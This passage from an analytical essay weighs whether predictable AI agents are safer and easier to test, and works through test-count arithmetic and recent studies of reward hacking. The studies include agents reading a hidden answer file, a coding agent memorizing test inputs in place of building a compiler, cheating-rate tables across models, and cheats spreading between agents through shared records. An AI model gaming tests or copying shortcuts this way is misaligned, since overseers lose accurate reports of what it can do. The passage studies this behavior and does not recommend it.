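average reward − k × entropy rate.

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per step about what happens next, given what has happened so far, and k sets the weight given to predictability. Unlike policy entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, the entropy rate also includes uncertainty in the environment. A robot that always takes the same route through a crowd has zero policy entropy, but its exact position a minute from now is still uncertain because people may get in its way.

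Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 per trip along an empty corridor, where every trip is the same. It gets 10.5 through a lobby, where it is equally likely to get straight through or have to wait, an uncertainty of 1 bit. If k is 1, the lobby is worth 9.5 and the robot takes the corridor. If the reward through the lobby were 12, the lobby would be worth 11 and the robot would choose it. The method therefore gives up some reward for behavior that people can anticipate.

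The penalty also discourages exploration, because an agent can't be certain what an untested action will do. It might even give the robot a reason to keep people out of the lobby to make its surroundings more predictable. And a predictable agent isn't necessarily reliable, as Jin and colleagues found when training lowered a reasoning model's entropy.

### How many tests are enough

The clearest safety advantage of a predictable agent is that it is cheaper to test. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a single failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be

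0.999^n,

which drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is 3 divided by the failure rate, so ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same conclusion about 1 in 1,000.

One run of a fully repeatable agent shows what it will do in a given situation. To reach this level of confidence for each of 200 standard requests, a bank would need 200 runs instead of 600,000.

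How much testing consistency saves depends on how many situations there are. Twenty yes-or-no details are enough to produce more than a million situations, and a run in one of them can't establish what the agent will do in the rest. Random failures have an advantage here because they show up about as often in testing as in use, whereas a consistent failure may occur only in situations that nobody tested.

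Suppose there are 1,000 equally common situations. One agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each run, whatever the situation. The other always fails in one situation and never in the rest, so both fail equally often in use. The table shows how likely each kind of testing is to reveal a failure.

| Testing | Random failures | One consistent failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs in randomly chosen situations | 95% | 95% |
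| One run in every situation | 63% | 100% |
| Three runs in each of 900 situations, not including the faulty one | 93% | 0% |

If customers' habits changed so that the faulty situation made up a tenth of all use, the consistent agent would fail in 10 percent of runs, while the random one would still fail in 0.1 percent. An attacker who discovered the situation could also make the consistent agent fail at will. But once engineers know about a consistent failure, they can easily reproduce it and check whether they have fixed it. This is harder with a random failure, which may not recur for thousands of runs.

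The weaker form of Premise 3 is therefore more convincing. A less predictable agent fails differently and needs different tests, but it isn't always less safe.

Agents that learn as they work are harder to test than either of these, because their behavior can change after the test. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid the answer to a word-guessing game in a file and had agents play ten games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the five models read the file in some runs. They often found it only after several games, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. What the agents discovered by chance while exploring became consistent behavior, and a tester who let each agent play only one game would have missed much of it.

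### How wider search finds shortcuts

Using that file is reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for training that leads a model to unintended solutions with a high reward. Researchers also use it for agents that exploit such solutions while they work.

Wider search can make an agent exploit a flawed objective more often. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the plans an agent could generate exploits a flaw in the scoring program, and any such plan scores higher than every plan that does the task as intended. An agent that compares ten plans will find an exploit in about 1 percent of runs. One that compares 100 will find one in about 10 percent, and one that compares 10,000 will find one in nearly every run. In this example, the agent with the widest search is the easiest to predict and also the least safe, which is the opposite of what one would expect from premise 3.

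*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more search has this effect on coding agents. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test needed both at once. The researchers called the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

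All of the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a real compiler. Giving agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the largest gaps often grew. For OpenAI's Codex agent, the gap was widest when the search kept the version with the best visible score. Unlike the tour lengths in annealing, this score could favor a program that did well only on the visible tests.

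The gap is an imperfect measure of cheating, because an agent that doesn't cheat will also have one if it can't get its features to work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but this could be because they were better at programming rather than because they cheated less.

Roth and colleagues measured deliberate shortcuts more directly by planting some that a program could detect. Most models used them more often as the games got harder, for example when they had fewer guesses. Forbidding hacking reduced it in every model but did not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly found that models that rarely cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A more capable agent may therefore cheat less on a given task because it can find an honest solution, but start cheating again when users give it harder tasks.

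### Whether cheating rises with capability

Recent comparisons don't show a steady rise. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 ordinary work scenarios. The table gives some of the results, including several that Faisal reported.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
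| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models, and both rarely cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a lot, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those methods from the effect of capability.

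Luo and colleagues found that cheating rose and then fell in newer models. They examined successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, and counted the tasks on which a model had clearly cheated, mostly by copying the official fix from the project's history. The share rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

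Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in cheating to better training, because the models had different access to the internet and to project histories. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task, which removes that task from the count. But this explains little of the change between the two Fable models, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67 percent of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

A low cheating rate in one setting doesn't guarantee good behavior in another. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cheating on these repairs, but it overstepped more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulations. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 had the highest rates of winning without cheating, at 58 and 57 percent, but Claude cheated in about 10 percent of its runs and GLM in 26 percent.

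Some capability does seem necessary for hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one training environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, along with signs that the model understood what its flawed grader would accept. Training matters too. Thaman's benchmark recorded cheating rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses this pair, does not draw a general conclusion about scale from differences between models.

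Cheating can also become more dangerous without becoming more common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm. If cheating fell from 10 percent of runs to 1 percent while the average harm per case grew a hundredfold, the expected harm per run would rise tenfold. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because the program that looks for cheating may miss some cases.

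### Shortcuts that spread between agents

When many agents search at once, all of them can use a shortcut once one agent finds it. If each of 256 agents had an independent 2 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 99.4 percent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents that can see a shared record of their teammates' work. The experiments used more than 20,000 agents running on six leading models. When the record was empty and the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". On new problems with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that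 had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent among those that had seen nothing.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Shared records therefore undermine a common safeguard against random failures: running several agents and trusting the majority answer. This works only if the agents make mistakes independently. If they have all read about the same shortcut, they may agree because they all cheated in the same way.
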